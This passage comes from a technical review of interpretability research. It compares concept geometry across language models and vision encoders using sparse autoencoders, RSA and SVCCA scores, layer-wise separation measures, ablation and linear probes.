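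$$y_i \cdot y_j = z_i^\top G z_j, \qquad G = A^\top A .$$

The matrix $G$ contains the dot products between a network's feature directions. If the feature values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the RSA score of two networks over many inputs is approximately the cosine between their $G$ matrices. The score therefore depends on how the feature directions overlap in each network, even when both networks represent the same features.

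For two independent random choices of $A$, the expected score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. With $m = 1{,}000$ neurons and $n = 10{,}000$ features, that is about 0.09. If each input activates few enough features, one could still recover every feature from either network's activations, so the low score doesn't indicate lost information. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks sharing only some of their features could score higher than two networks with identical features, if the second pair compressed its features more.

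Random projections are a worst case, because networks trained on similar data may well overlap their features in similar ways, and real features are correlated. The paper acknowledges both points. It also tests real networks by comparing DINO and CLIP, two vision encoders, at corresponding layers. For most pairs and layers, linear regression predicted one model's activations better from the other's SAE latents than from the other's raw activations. This test didn't use RSA, and I don't find it decisive, because the latents had two advantages unrelated to superposition. The SAEs were trained jointly, with a loss that rewarded reconstructing each model's activations from the other's latents, and the latents outnumbered the original coordinates by two to one.

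This doesn't affect RSA when it compares concept vectors from two methods at one layer, because both methods use the same activations and hence the same $A$. Between networks, the effect depends on the concepts. In 768 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have cosines of about 0.036, positive or negative, and these small overlaps are likely to differ between networks. If a study uses 20 unrelated concepts, the order of their distances is mostly accidental, and the RSA score could be near zero even for networks with the same features. If it includes groups such as cat, dog and wolf, with cosines around 0.5 or more, accidental overlaps of this size hardly matter.

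### SAE dictionaries in two sizes of Gemma

One can also compare the decoder directions of two SAEs trained on different language models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The items are latents rather than inputs or named concepts, so one first has to decide which latents in the two SAEs correspond.

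Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one in the other SAE whose activations correlated most with its own. This required both models to split text into the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 10–30% of the pairs usually remained. They then computed RSA and SVCCA on the decoder directions of those pairs. Because they paired latents by activations and scored them on decoder directions, they avoided the circularity of choosing latents by their cosines.

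Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, both near the middle of their models, had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Pairing the same latents at random gave scores of 0.009 and 0.0004. Across several pairs of models, middle layers matched best.

*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure on these two models in more detail. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model (54% of the way through) and layer 19 of the larger one (45%). Other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of 42 in the larger model averaged 0.37. RSA scores were lower but followed the same pattern, with a maximum of 0.22, values of 0.15 to 0.20 in the middle layers, and values below 0.08 in the earliest and latest layers.

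Although an RSA score of 0.22 is low, other comparisons suggest that SAE dictionaries rarely score much higher. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its own instruction-tuned version, two models that should be very similar, and obtained an RSA score of 0.25 and an SVCCA score of 0.84. RSA scores may be low because most pairs of latents are unrelated and nearly orthogonal, which would make the order of their distances largely accidental, as it is for a set of unrelated concepts.

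Scores for groups of related latents need more careful interpretation. Lan and colleagues selected latents for topics such as time, countries and emotions in two small Pythia models. The 24 emotion latents had an SVCCA of 0.83 and the 228 time latents had 0.59, but random pairings averaged 0.15 for emotions and 0.05 for time, because smaller groups score higher by chance. Son and colleagues combined topics and report 0.63 for nature with people but only 0.03 for countries with people, which they attribute to countries and people being a less natural combination. But the first score comes from layer 10 of both models, and the second from layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, so the layers could explain the difference just as well.

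Similar activations did not guarantee similar geometry in Son and colleagues' comparison. The average activation correlation between paired latents was highest for some pairs of early layers and one pair of late layers, where SVCCA and RSA scores were low. This fits the theorem that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other.

The peak in the middle layers could come from differences in SAE reliability, so it doesn't establish that concept geometries stop converging before the end of the network. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds on one model share fewer latents in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle. A comparison between models would therefore score lower in those layers even if the models were equally similar at every depth. Random pairing, the baseline in both Gemma comparisons, cannot rule this out. The right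 baseline is a second SAE trained on the same model at the same layer. Lan and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M and obtained an average same-layer SVCCA of only 0.376, but they trained those SAEs on about 1% of the data used for the public ones. A similar comparison at every layer of Gemma would show how much of the drop at either end comes from the models and how much from the SAEs.

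## At what depth do concepts become readable in language models?

The traditional answer is that grammar becomes readable in earlier layers than meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on the layers of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google, and reported in 2019 that shallow layers encode mostly surface features and syntax, while deeper layers encode meaning. Henry's *The Concept Allocation Zone* recounts this history and also describes the logit lens, a 2020 technique that converts the activation at a middle layer directly into scores for the next token, as though the model ended there. This works for concepts that correspond to particular words, but no single token stands for credibility or refusal. Tracking concepts like these through the network requires a concept vector at each layer.

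Recent studies have computed such vectors either for a few concepts in many models or for many concepts in a few models. In these studies, a concept is usually readable over a wide range of depths, and the layer where it is clearest varies with the model, the example texts and the scoring rule.

### Separation, coherence and velocity

Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each of seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. The 35 models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and six of them were instruction-tuned. Henry defines the separation at layer $l$ as

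$$S(l) = \frac{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-\right)}} .$$

The numerator is the length of the difference between the class means. The denominator is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an example and its class mean.

Because $S$ divides by the total scatter, it doesn't by itself determine a probe's accuracy. Suppose $S = 0.1$ at a layer with 2,000 coordinates. If the scatter is the same in every direction, each direction has only 1/2,000 of the variance, so the class averages are $0.1 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations apart along the line joining them. A threshold halfway between them classifies about 99% of examples correctly. But if all the scatter lies evenly in 20 directions, and the line between the averages is one of them, the gap is only 0.45 standard deviations and the accuracy is 59%.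 A concept can therefore be easy to read at a layer where $S$ is low, and a probe may first succeed at a different layer from the one where $S$ peaks.

$S$ also does not drop to zero when a concept is absent, because the averages of two random samples always differ a little. With $N$ examples in each class, this difference alone gives an $S$ of about $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 0.09 for 250 examples.

Henry's second measure, coherence, is

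$$C(l) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i} ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. It is the share of the variance that lies along the single widest direction. High coherence could mean that the concept dominates the layer, but it could also mean that the texts vary mostly in length or topic. Henry therefore interprets coherence only together with separation, and the two often move apart. For causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, coherence peaks about a quarter of the way through and is already falling by layer 23, where separation has its deepest peak.

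Velocity is the rate at which separation changes. Henry averages $S$ over three adjacent layers and then takes the difference between one layer and the next, which simplifies to

$$v(l) = \frac{S(l+1) - S(l-2)}{3} .$$

A positive velocity means that the classes are moving apart. Henry uses velocity only to illustrate the curves, and locates concepts by the peaks of $S$.

### Most concepts have more than one peak

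Henry cuts each separation curve at the low points between its peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. The first zone starts at the first block and the last ends at the final layer, so every layer belongs to some zone for every concept. We therefore can't tell whether a concept is readable at a layer just from knowing that the layer is in a zone.

The companion study, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, covers 17 concepts in 29 base models. Henry found more than one zone in 380 of the 493 combinations of concept and model. The average was 2.2 zones per combination.

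These counts depend on how far a peak must stand out to be counted. In GPT-2 XL, requiring a peak to stand out by 10% of the curve's maximum gives seven zones for the seven concepts, so someone could reasonably report that each concept emerges once. Lowering the requirement to 0.5%, as Henry does, gives ten zones.

To decide which zone matters most, Henry gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = (1 + k)\,\frac{p}{\bar S}\,\sqrt{\frac{w}{L}} .$$

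Here $p$ is the peak's prominence, meaning its height above the higher of the two low points beside it, and $\bar S$ is the average separation over all layers. $k$ is the coherence at the peak divided by the average coherence, $w$ is the width of the zone in layers, and $L$ is the number of layers in the model. The score favours peaks that stand out, occur where coherence is high, and belong to wide zones, so a tall peak can score lower than a shorter one in a wider zone.

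The top-scoring zone for a concept can be at very different depths in different models. For causation, the main peak in OPT-2.7B is at layer 4, 12% of the way through, with other peaks at layers 1 and 23. In GPT-2 XL, the only peak is at layer 25, 52% of the way through. The depth can also change with the examples used. In version 1 of the study, the main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL was at 60% of the depth. It moved to 94% in version 2, after Henry rebuilt the set of examples.

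A concept's direction also seems to differ between its peaks. Henry compared the difference of means at a shallow peak with that at a deep peak in 34 cases. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, well above the about 0.02 expected from random vectors but far from 1.

The shallow peak may reflect telltale words, such as "reliable" or "dubious" for credibility, while the deep peak reflects the meaning of the whole text. If so, the vector at the shallow peak should be more similar to the embeddings of those words than the vector at the deep peak is. Henry found that the cosines with those embeddings were about 0.02 at both peaks. This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, since the first few blocks could detect the words and write the result in some other direction.

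### Seven predictions and no confirmations

Henry published seven predictions in April 2026, before running the full analysis. Version 1 reported one as supported and another as partially supported, but version 2, from August, confirms none of the seven.

| Prediction | Result in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept's direction works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the choice of layer hardly affected suppression, and late layers caused the least damage to other abilities |
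| Concepts peak in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory only. A weak correlation (0.29) across six concepts, which Henry ranked for abstractness |
| After its peak, separation falls more for concepts whose words have similar output vectors | Not testable, because it assumed a single peak |
| Early peaks in one model align with early peaks in another, and late with late | Deferred to later work. Version 1 had reported support |
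| Early peaks align with the embeddings of related words | Not supported |
| Architecture, rather than size, determines how often concepts have several peaks | Undecided. The test, on 26 models, was too weak |

The prediction about order matters most for the old view that grammar comes before meaning. Henry measured agreement in order with Kendall's tau, which is the number of concept pairs that appear in the same order in a given model as in the average over models, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Version 1 reported a median tau of 0.473, with a positive value in all 26 models. Henry could not reproduce this in version 2, which reports a median of 0.05. With seven concepts, and so 21 pairs, that is equivalent to 11 in the expected order and 10 in the opposite order.

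The result changes sharply with the definition of a concept's main peak. Version 2 uses the zone with the highest score. With the tallest peak instead, the median tau would be 0.43, equivalent to 15 of the 21 concept pairs being in the same order. A third paper in Henry's series uses the tallest peak for 17 concepts in 28 models and finds a median tau of 0.404. In that paper, specificity peaks earliest, at an average depth of 21%, and exfiltration (smuggling data out) peaks latest, at 81%. Models may therefore share a loose order from grammatical concepts to complex behaviour, but the seven-concept data provide little support for it, and Henry was right to withdraw the stronger claim.

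There may be no finer ordering of concepts by depth. In GPT-2 XL, five of the seven concepts have their main peaks between layers 21 and 25, or 44% to 52% of the way through the model. Differences that small are easily lost when the examples change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts for the seven-concept study. When Henry later repeated the peak analysis in four models with texts from 14 generators, the broad order of concept types held, but the median shift in a concept's peak was about nine percentage points of depth, more than the spread of those five concepts.

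Henry's choice to read the final token could also shift the measured depths. As the study notes, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the fixed chat formatting that follows. A study that reads one fixed position could therefore place one of these concepts too late or miss it.

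Concepts tend to become harder to read again towards the output. Henry's third paper reports an average decay ratio of 0.848 between a concept's last peak and the final layer, which appears to mean that about 85% of the separation remains. This would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that concepts were harder to tell apart towards the end of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The final layers must predict the next token, and a distinction that doesn't affect that token may take up less of the activation there.

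### Why a concept's vector turns

Henry's differences of means had an average cosine of only 0.285 between the start and end of a zone. It is tempting to conclude that the model moves the concept from one direction to another, but the residual stream allows a simpler explanation. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the difference of means changes by addition too:

$$d_l = d_{l-1} + e_l ,$$

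where $e_l$ is the average output of block $l$ on positive examples minus its average output on negative ones.

Suppose $d$ is $(1, 0)$ at the start of a zone, and the blocks inside the zone add $(0, 3.4)$. At the end, $d$ is $(1, 3.4)$, and its cosine with the starting vector is 0.28, a turn of almost 74 degrees. The original component is still present at full strength, so a probe that reads the first coordinate might work as well as before. But the blocks could also produce the same low cosine by cancelling the original component and writing the concept in a new direction.

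The ratio

$$\frac{d_{\text{start}} \cdot d_{\text{end}}}{\|d_{\text{start}}\|^2}$$

would help distinguish these cases. It is 1 if the blocks leave the starting component alone and close to 0 if they erase it. Henry scales every vector to length 1 before comparing them, which discards the information this test needs. The cosines therefore show that the dominant direction changes, but they don't show that a model abandons its earlier encoding.

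Sampling noise could also explain part of the low average. If the examples are independent, two differences of means, each computed from $N$ positive and $N$ negative examples, have an expected cosine of roughly

$$r = \frac{N S^2}{N S^2 + 2} ,$$

where $S$ is the true separation. With 125 pairs in each half of the data, Henry's reliability of 0.970 at the peak layers corresponds to $S \approx 0.72$. At the start of a zone, $S$ can be much lower. If it is 0.1 there and 0.7 at the end, a concept whose direction never changed would have an expected cosine of about 0.74 between the two layers with all 250 pairs. Getting down to 0.285 through noise alone would require a true separation of about 0.03 at the start.

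Henry describes separation as near zero in the earliest layers, so noise probably accounts for some of the turning in zones that begin there. This noise should matter less than the formula suggests, because the examples at both layers come from the same texts, and the texts' peculiarities carry over between layers. The cosines of 0.12 to 0.41 between concept vectors at shallow and deep peaks are better evidence that the vectors turn, because separation is at a local maximum at both depths.

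The average of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the layers. Longer zones give a vector more layers in which to turn, and the correlation between a zone's length and its start-to-end cosine was −0.53. A different threshold for peaks would therefore change the average even if the models stayed the same. Henry also reports the largest turn between two adjacent layers, which is almost unrelated to zone length. Measured as one minus the cosine, this turn averaged 0.380, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62 between the two vectors.

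All 29 models show some turning, but the amount varies. The average start-to-end cosine runs from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

### Are vectors from later layers better?

If a concept's vector turns while separation rises and falls, a vector from after the turn might be more useful than one from the peak. Henry tested this by ablation, which removes the part of every activation that lies along a unit vector $u$:

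$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u .$$

For each concept and model, one condition removed the concept's vector at the peak of every zone. The other took the vector from the end of each zone and removed it at the next layer, which Henry calls the handoff layer. The condition that left less separation at the model's final layer counted as better.

The handoff layers did better in 341 of 493 cases, or 69%. In the 23 models for which Henry reports effect sizes, they removed about eight percentage points more of the separation on average. In a separate test at the handoff layers, using the concept's vector removed 66% of the separation on average, compared with 0.07% for random vectors.

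But handoff layers are always at or after the peaks, and ablating later layers has a built-in advantage because the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the distinction. Henry therefore needed control layers at similar depths. The first control seemed to favour the handoff layers, in 361 of 382 cases and by 42 percentage points, but it compared ablation at several handoff layers (2.57 on average) with ablation at a single control layer that was usually much shallower.

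When each handoff layer was compared with one control layer matched for depth, the handoff layer did better in only 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Henry concludes that the handoff layers' advantage over the peaks comes from depth, and that the end of the turn has no special importance.

That conclusion is probably right, though the control is imperfect. A concept's last zone always ends at the final layer, so no later layer can serve as a control. In 453 of the 493 cases, Henry had to take at least one control from inside a zone, as close as possible to the handoff layer. Vectors in neighbouring layers are often similar, so comparing them could miss a modest benefit of waiting until the turn is over. Only 40 cases had all their controls outside the zones, and 17 of those came from one model with a layer missing from its stored data.

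The results also vary by model. For 12 of 17 concepts, ablation at GPT-2's handoff layers increased the final separation instead of reducing it. The same happened for 10 of 17 concepts in GPT-2 Medium and for none in the other models. In another test on 13 models, the handoff layers did better than randomly placed layers in 169 of 221 cases, but they did worse in most cases in GPT-2 and two Qwen models.

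"Settled" overstates how stable the vectors are at the end of a zone. Where there is a next layer, their average cosine with that layer's vector is 0.828. If a vector turned by that much in each of four successive steps, in unrelated directions, its cosine with the starting vector would fall to about 0.47. Henry did not measure whether the vectors keep turning all the way to the output.

None of these comparisons measures how accurately a probe classifies new text, which matters for Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes in that model separate held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, but two differences of means from separate halves of the data have a cosine of only 0.760 at the peak. Henry attributes the low cosine to contrasts spread over many more dimensions than in other models, which makes 250 pairs too few for a stable average. The concept is readable in Gemma-2-2B even though its vector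 is poorly determined, and an ablation that uses the vector gives little evidence of where the concept is.

### Emotion concepts and vectors from stories

A concept's vector may change direction from layer to layer while its relations to other concepts stay the same. In a 2026 study at Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the activations on stories about each emotion and subtracting the average over all emotions. According to Henry, emotions with similar meanings had similar vectors, and the main axes of the geometry were valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). This geometry was stable across layers, particularly from the early-middle to the late ones.

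Emotions are a favourable case for finding stable geometry because many of them are closely related. Subtracting the average over emotions also removes any component they all share, which would hide changes in that component.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the story method to 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story has a counterpart with the same setup, so the two differ mainly in the concept. The researchers computed differences of means at every layer of six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

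They averaged over all of a story's tokens after the first 50, while Henry read only the last token, so concepts could become readable at earlier layers in their data than in Henry's. As with Henry's moral-valence pairs, each vector points from one concept to its opposite, so the one for honesty and deception may not detect whether a text is about honesty at all.

Classifying texts takes fewer stories than finding a stable direction. At the layer where each model classified best, vectors from 8 stories per side had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, but two such vectors from separate stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors from separate halves of the full set had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995.

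The formula for $r$ describes this growth fairly well. A cosine of 0.92 with 128 stories implies a separation of about 0.42, which predicts cosines of 0.42 with 8 stories and 0.98 with 500. The first prediction falls in the observed range, but the second is slightly low, perhaps because the halves contained similar mixtures of languages and genres. The formula also implies that a layer with half the separation needs four times as many examples for an equally reliable vector.

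Scherbakov and colleagues' reliability results also support Henry's explanation of the problem with Gemma. They tested Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, and with 1,000 stories per side its vectors were about as reproducible as the other models'. The model's larger size and the averaging over tokens may also have helped.

The vectors also work on texts that were not used to compute them. When the researchers left one language out of the computation and tested on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.997. They also searched samples of real chats and web pages for texts whose middle-layer activations lay far towards either end of each vector. A language model judge confirmed at least one example of every concept pair in every model family. Changing the prompt around the stories made little difference to the vectors. In Qwen3-8B, at layer 24 of 36, vectors from different prompt formats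 had average cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.97.

The most relevant evidence about depth comes from a steering experiment in which Scherbakov and colleagues added a concept's vector to the activations while the model wrote. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma, and a broad range of middle layers worked well. These results show that, for nearly all of the concepts tested, the middle layers already contain a direction that changes what the model writes. But the experiment covered only the middle third of each model, so it cannot show that the middle layers are better than the early or late ones.

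## At what depth do concepts become readable in vision encoders?

Concepts become readable in a clearer order in vision encoders than in language models. Colours and textures are easiest to find in the early layers, some properties of a scene in the middle layers, and objects in the late layers. The depth at which a concept becomes readable also depends on the encoder's training and on which token researchers read.

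### From colours to objects

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested this order in four vision transformers with the same architecture (12 blocks, 768 coordinates) but different training. One was trained to classify labelled images, CLIP to match images with captions, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) to fill in missing parts of images, while DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images.

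Dorszewski and colleagues labelled individual neurons with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method. A separate CLIP model scores 113,305 images against 20,000 common English words. The method then takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly and gives the neuron the word whose scores fit those images best. A neuron that responds most to lawns, frogs and limes would get the label "green". Many neurons have no clear label, so the researchers kept only those whose match was better than the average for their layer, which left about 320 of the 768 in each block.

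In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks, and made up almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle of the MAE. Objects, animals and plants were rare at first but dominated the late blocks. The number of different labels rose from under 100 in the early blocks to about twice that in the late ones.

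English vocabulary explains part of this rise. The filtered vocabulary included only 45 colours but 449 objects and machines, so a block full of colour neurons has to repeat labels. In the first block of the supervised model, 19 neurons had the label "green". A second measure avoids this problem. Dorszewski and colleagues took the five images that most activated each neuron and estimated how complex they would look to a person. Average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose again in the last block.

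Units in the early layers of a convolutional network respond only to small areas of the image, so the architecture forces simple features to come before complex ones. Attention lets a vision transformer combine distant patches in its first block, but the transformers had much the same sequence of categories as the convolutional network ResNet50. The main difference was in the middle layers, where ResNet50 had more texture neurons and the transformers had more neurons for objects and natural things. Detecting an object therefore seems to take several steps of computation even when the whole image is available from the start.

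These labels describe only what each block adds to the residual stream, not everything the stream contains, because the neurons are the outputs of the block's multilayer perceptron. If the last block has few colour neurons, it adds little about colour, but a linear probe may still be able to read a colour signal from the first block. Dorszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study of convolutional networks in which simple features stayed available in this way. The method also misses any concept that the model spreads over many neurons.

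The concepts found in the late blocks change with the task. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to classify eight kinds of blood cell, the share of colour and texture neurons rose, while the shares for objects, activities and natural things fell. Fine-tuning on 200 bird species also produced more colour neurons, but on average only slightly more neurons for natural things. Both kinds of fine-tuning reduced the number of different labels in the late blocks.

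### Photographs, written words and the link between them

*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) compares training objectives using three encoders of about a billion parameters each: a CLIP model, an MAE and a DINO model of the same type as DINOv2. The aim was to find the depth at which an encoder connects a photograph of a horse with a picture of the written word "horse".

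They took photographs from 143 categories and made pictures of the category names in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds. At each layer, they trained one logistic probe to classify the photographs and another to classify the pictures of words. To test for a link between the two, they trained a probe on one kind of picture and tested it on the other. They rescaled every accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors:

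$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} .$$

In CLIP, the score for photographs rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and the score for written words followed from about 60%. The score for the link began to improve noticeably only after 90%. In the DINO model and the MAE, probes classified both photographs and words well by 60–70% of the depth, but the score for the link stayed near chance at every layer.

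CLIP's training may explain why the link appears late. The training compares a caption only with the encoder's final output, so a photograph of a horse and a picture of the word "horse" need similar vectors only at the end. CLIP also has many examples from which to learn the link. Karki and colleagues cite earlier work showing that about half of CLIP's training images contain text, and that most of those have captions repeating it.

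The other two models' failure to link words with photographs is less conclusive than it looks. If the activations for all pictures of words differed from those for all photographs by the same large vector, a probe trained on photographs might put every word into the same few categories, even if the difference between "horse" and "dog" were identical in the two sets. Subtracting each set's average would remove this offset. Karki and colleagues also matched photographs with words by cosine similarity, without a probe. The DINO model and the MAE again stayed near chance, but a constant offset can distort cosine similarities too.

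CLIP's link between photographs and words depends on more than the shapes of letters. Karki and colleagues paired each of 90 category names with an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" with "house". In CLIP's early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both words, but in the deepest layers it was more similar to "horse". The other two encoders did not show this difference at any layer.

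The deepest layers of CLIP could also match phrases such as "3 apples" or "tiny orange" with suitable pictures more often than chance, but most matches were wrong. Number was the easiest property to match and spatial direction the hardest.

In probes on the written words alone, features became readable in an order similar to the one Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. In CLIP, letters and word length were readable early, parts of speech were clearest in the middle, and categories of meaning, such as animal or tool, became readable at around 90% of the depth. The other two encoders contained plenty of information about letters, much less about grammar, and almost none about meaning.

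These differences between objectives may shrink with scale. Karki and colleagues tested DINO models with 300 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and only the largest showed a clear link between words and photographs, again in its deep layers. It had also trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, so the extra data could explain the result. In the two smaller models, the score for written words rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end. Training on images with more text largely prevented the fall, but only modestly strengthened the link between words and photographs. The best layer for reading written words therefore depends on both the training data and the objective.

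### Why the early class token looks empty

Karki and colleagues computed both the class token and the average of the patch tokens at each layer, but describe a single sequence for each model. The choice between class token and patch average can matter a great deal in early layers, before attention has moved much information into the class token.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They found that the latents were hardly active in the early layers, and they conclude in the supplement that the early class token contains "no information".

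The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an SAE's latents can stay at zero even when information is present. Suppose the class token at some layer is an average vector plus $s$ times a direction of length 1, where $s$ varies from image to image. The SAE can reproduce the average with its shared vector $b$. Even if a latent has exactly the right decoder direction, the L1 penalty lowers its best activation from $s$ to $s - \beta/2$, so the latent stays at zero whenever $s$ is below $\beta/2$.

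With $\beta = 1$, for example, the latent would stay off if $s$ were 0.3 for dog photos and 0.1 for the rest, even though a threshold at 0.2 would separate them perfectly. Early class tokens probably differ little between images, so an SAE could fail there even when a linear probe would succeed. Rescaling the activations to the same spread at every layer, or training a probe on them, would show whether the early class token is uninformative.

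The patch tokens contain the content of the image from the start. Every concept, including colour, may therefore appear to emerge late in a study that reads only the class token.

In later layers, Olson and colleagues tested whether latents represent broad categories. Their measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it was active, found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them, and calculated

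$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the latent is active}}{\text{all ImageNet classes in that category}} .$$

If a latent is active on 60 of 120 dog breeds and nothing else, its coverage is 0.5. If it is also active on teapots, the smallest category containing all these classes might include nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its coverage would drop to about 0.06. A single stray class can therefore lower coverage sharply, as the paper acknowledges. Any latent that is active on just one class has the maximum coverage of 1.

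At layer 24, 60% of the way through the encoder, most latents were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. The number with high coverage rose over layers 28, 32 and 36. At layer 36, 90 latents completely covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks with rays.

Only 479 of the 491,520 latents across all 40 layers, about one in a thousand, had coverage above 0.99. Six random directions and none of the model's own coordinates passed that threshold, so the SAEs found structure that is unlikely to arise by chance. But this shows only that some broad categories have their own latent in late layers. A linear probe might read the same categories in earlier layers.

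Coverage is also only one way to score an SAE, and another score might favour a different layer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on the same SAEs. They used three types of SAE, three image sets, and patch embeddings from three encoders, including DINOv2.

The main score measures how well a language model can explain a latent. One model captions small sections of the images that activate the latent most. A language model infers from the captions what the latent responds to, then uses that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on sections of other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The alternative, the monosemanticity score, depends on how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another.

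On DINOv2 embeddings of bird photographs, a standard SAE and a matching pursuit SAE got almost the same explanation score (0.349 and 0.348), but the standard SAE's monosemanticity score was more than five times as high (0.050 and 0.009). Across all 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and image set, the two scores did not correlate clearly with each other, and neither correlated strongly with measures such as reconstruction quality.

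A small survey gives some reason to prefer the explanation score, which had a correlation of 0.62 with the same score computed from people's explanations and predictions. However, the survey used so few images that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. A peak in a single score is therefore weak evidence that concepts are easiest for people to understand at that layer. The evidence would be stronger if several scores peaked at the same depth.

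### Distances and surfaces are clearest in the middle

Some information becomes harder to read in the last layers. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained probes to predict how far each part of a scene is from the camera and which way its surfaces face. In DINOv2, this information was clearest in the middle layers and then weakened, while probes got better at naming the objects in each part of the picture.

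A likely reason is that DINOv2's training rewards similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. The crops often show the same objects at different positions and sizes, so by the last layer, what an object is may matter more than where it is. A late layer might work best for finding a "dog" vector, but a middle layer is a better starting point for "near the camera".

The training objective makes a large difference here too. Zhou and colleagues compared DINOv2 with an MAE and with iBOT, which combines elements of both kinds of training. They used four layers at once to predict distances with a linear probe, a nonlinear probe that still treated each patch separately, and a probe that combined information from different patches. The table shows the percentage of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

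| Encoder | Linear probe | Nonlinear, separate patches | Nonlinear, combined patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| iBOT | 82 | 84 | 85 |
| MAE | 60 | 64 | 70 |

In DINOv2, a linear probe does nearly as well as the strongest probe. In the MAE, the strongest probe scores ten percentage points higher than the linear one, so some of the information about distance is present but can't be extracted linearly. But even the strongest probe on the MAE does much worse than a linear probe on DINOv2. The MAE may contain less information about distance, or may hold it in a form that none of these probes can extract.

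Zhou and colleagues also looked at how the linear probe's weights were divided among the four layers. For DINOv2, certain intermediate layers had much more than an equal share, while for MAE and iBOT the weights were spread almost evenly. A probe's weights are a filter, so they are an imperfect guide to where information is. Still, the contrast suggests that a peak in the middle is not a general property of vision transformers.

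A single concept vector also describes distance poorly. Zhou and colleagues reduced the activations to the directions that mattered most to the linear probe and measured how much accuracy remained. The MAE needed 32 directions to recover over 98% of its linear score, and DINOv2 needed at least 64. These are few compared with the thousands of coordinates in four layers, but far more than the one direction a single concept vector provides.

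### One measure for images and text

All these results come from vision encoders, and most of the evidence on language models uses different measures. Tang and colleagues applied one measure to both kinds of model. They describe the region a concept occupies as a capsule with a central direction, a maximum angle from it, and a minimum and maximum length.

To fit a capsule, they scale the activations on 50 positive examples to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1 to get the central direction $a$. An activation $x$ lies inside the capsule if

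$$1 - \frac{x \cdot a}{\|x\|} \le s_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_{\text{low}} \le \|x\| \le n_{\text{high}} .$$

Here $s_a$ is the largest cosine distance between $a$ and any of the 50 examples, and $n_{\text{low}}$ and $n_{\text{high}}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest examples.

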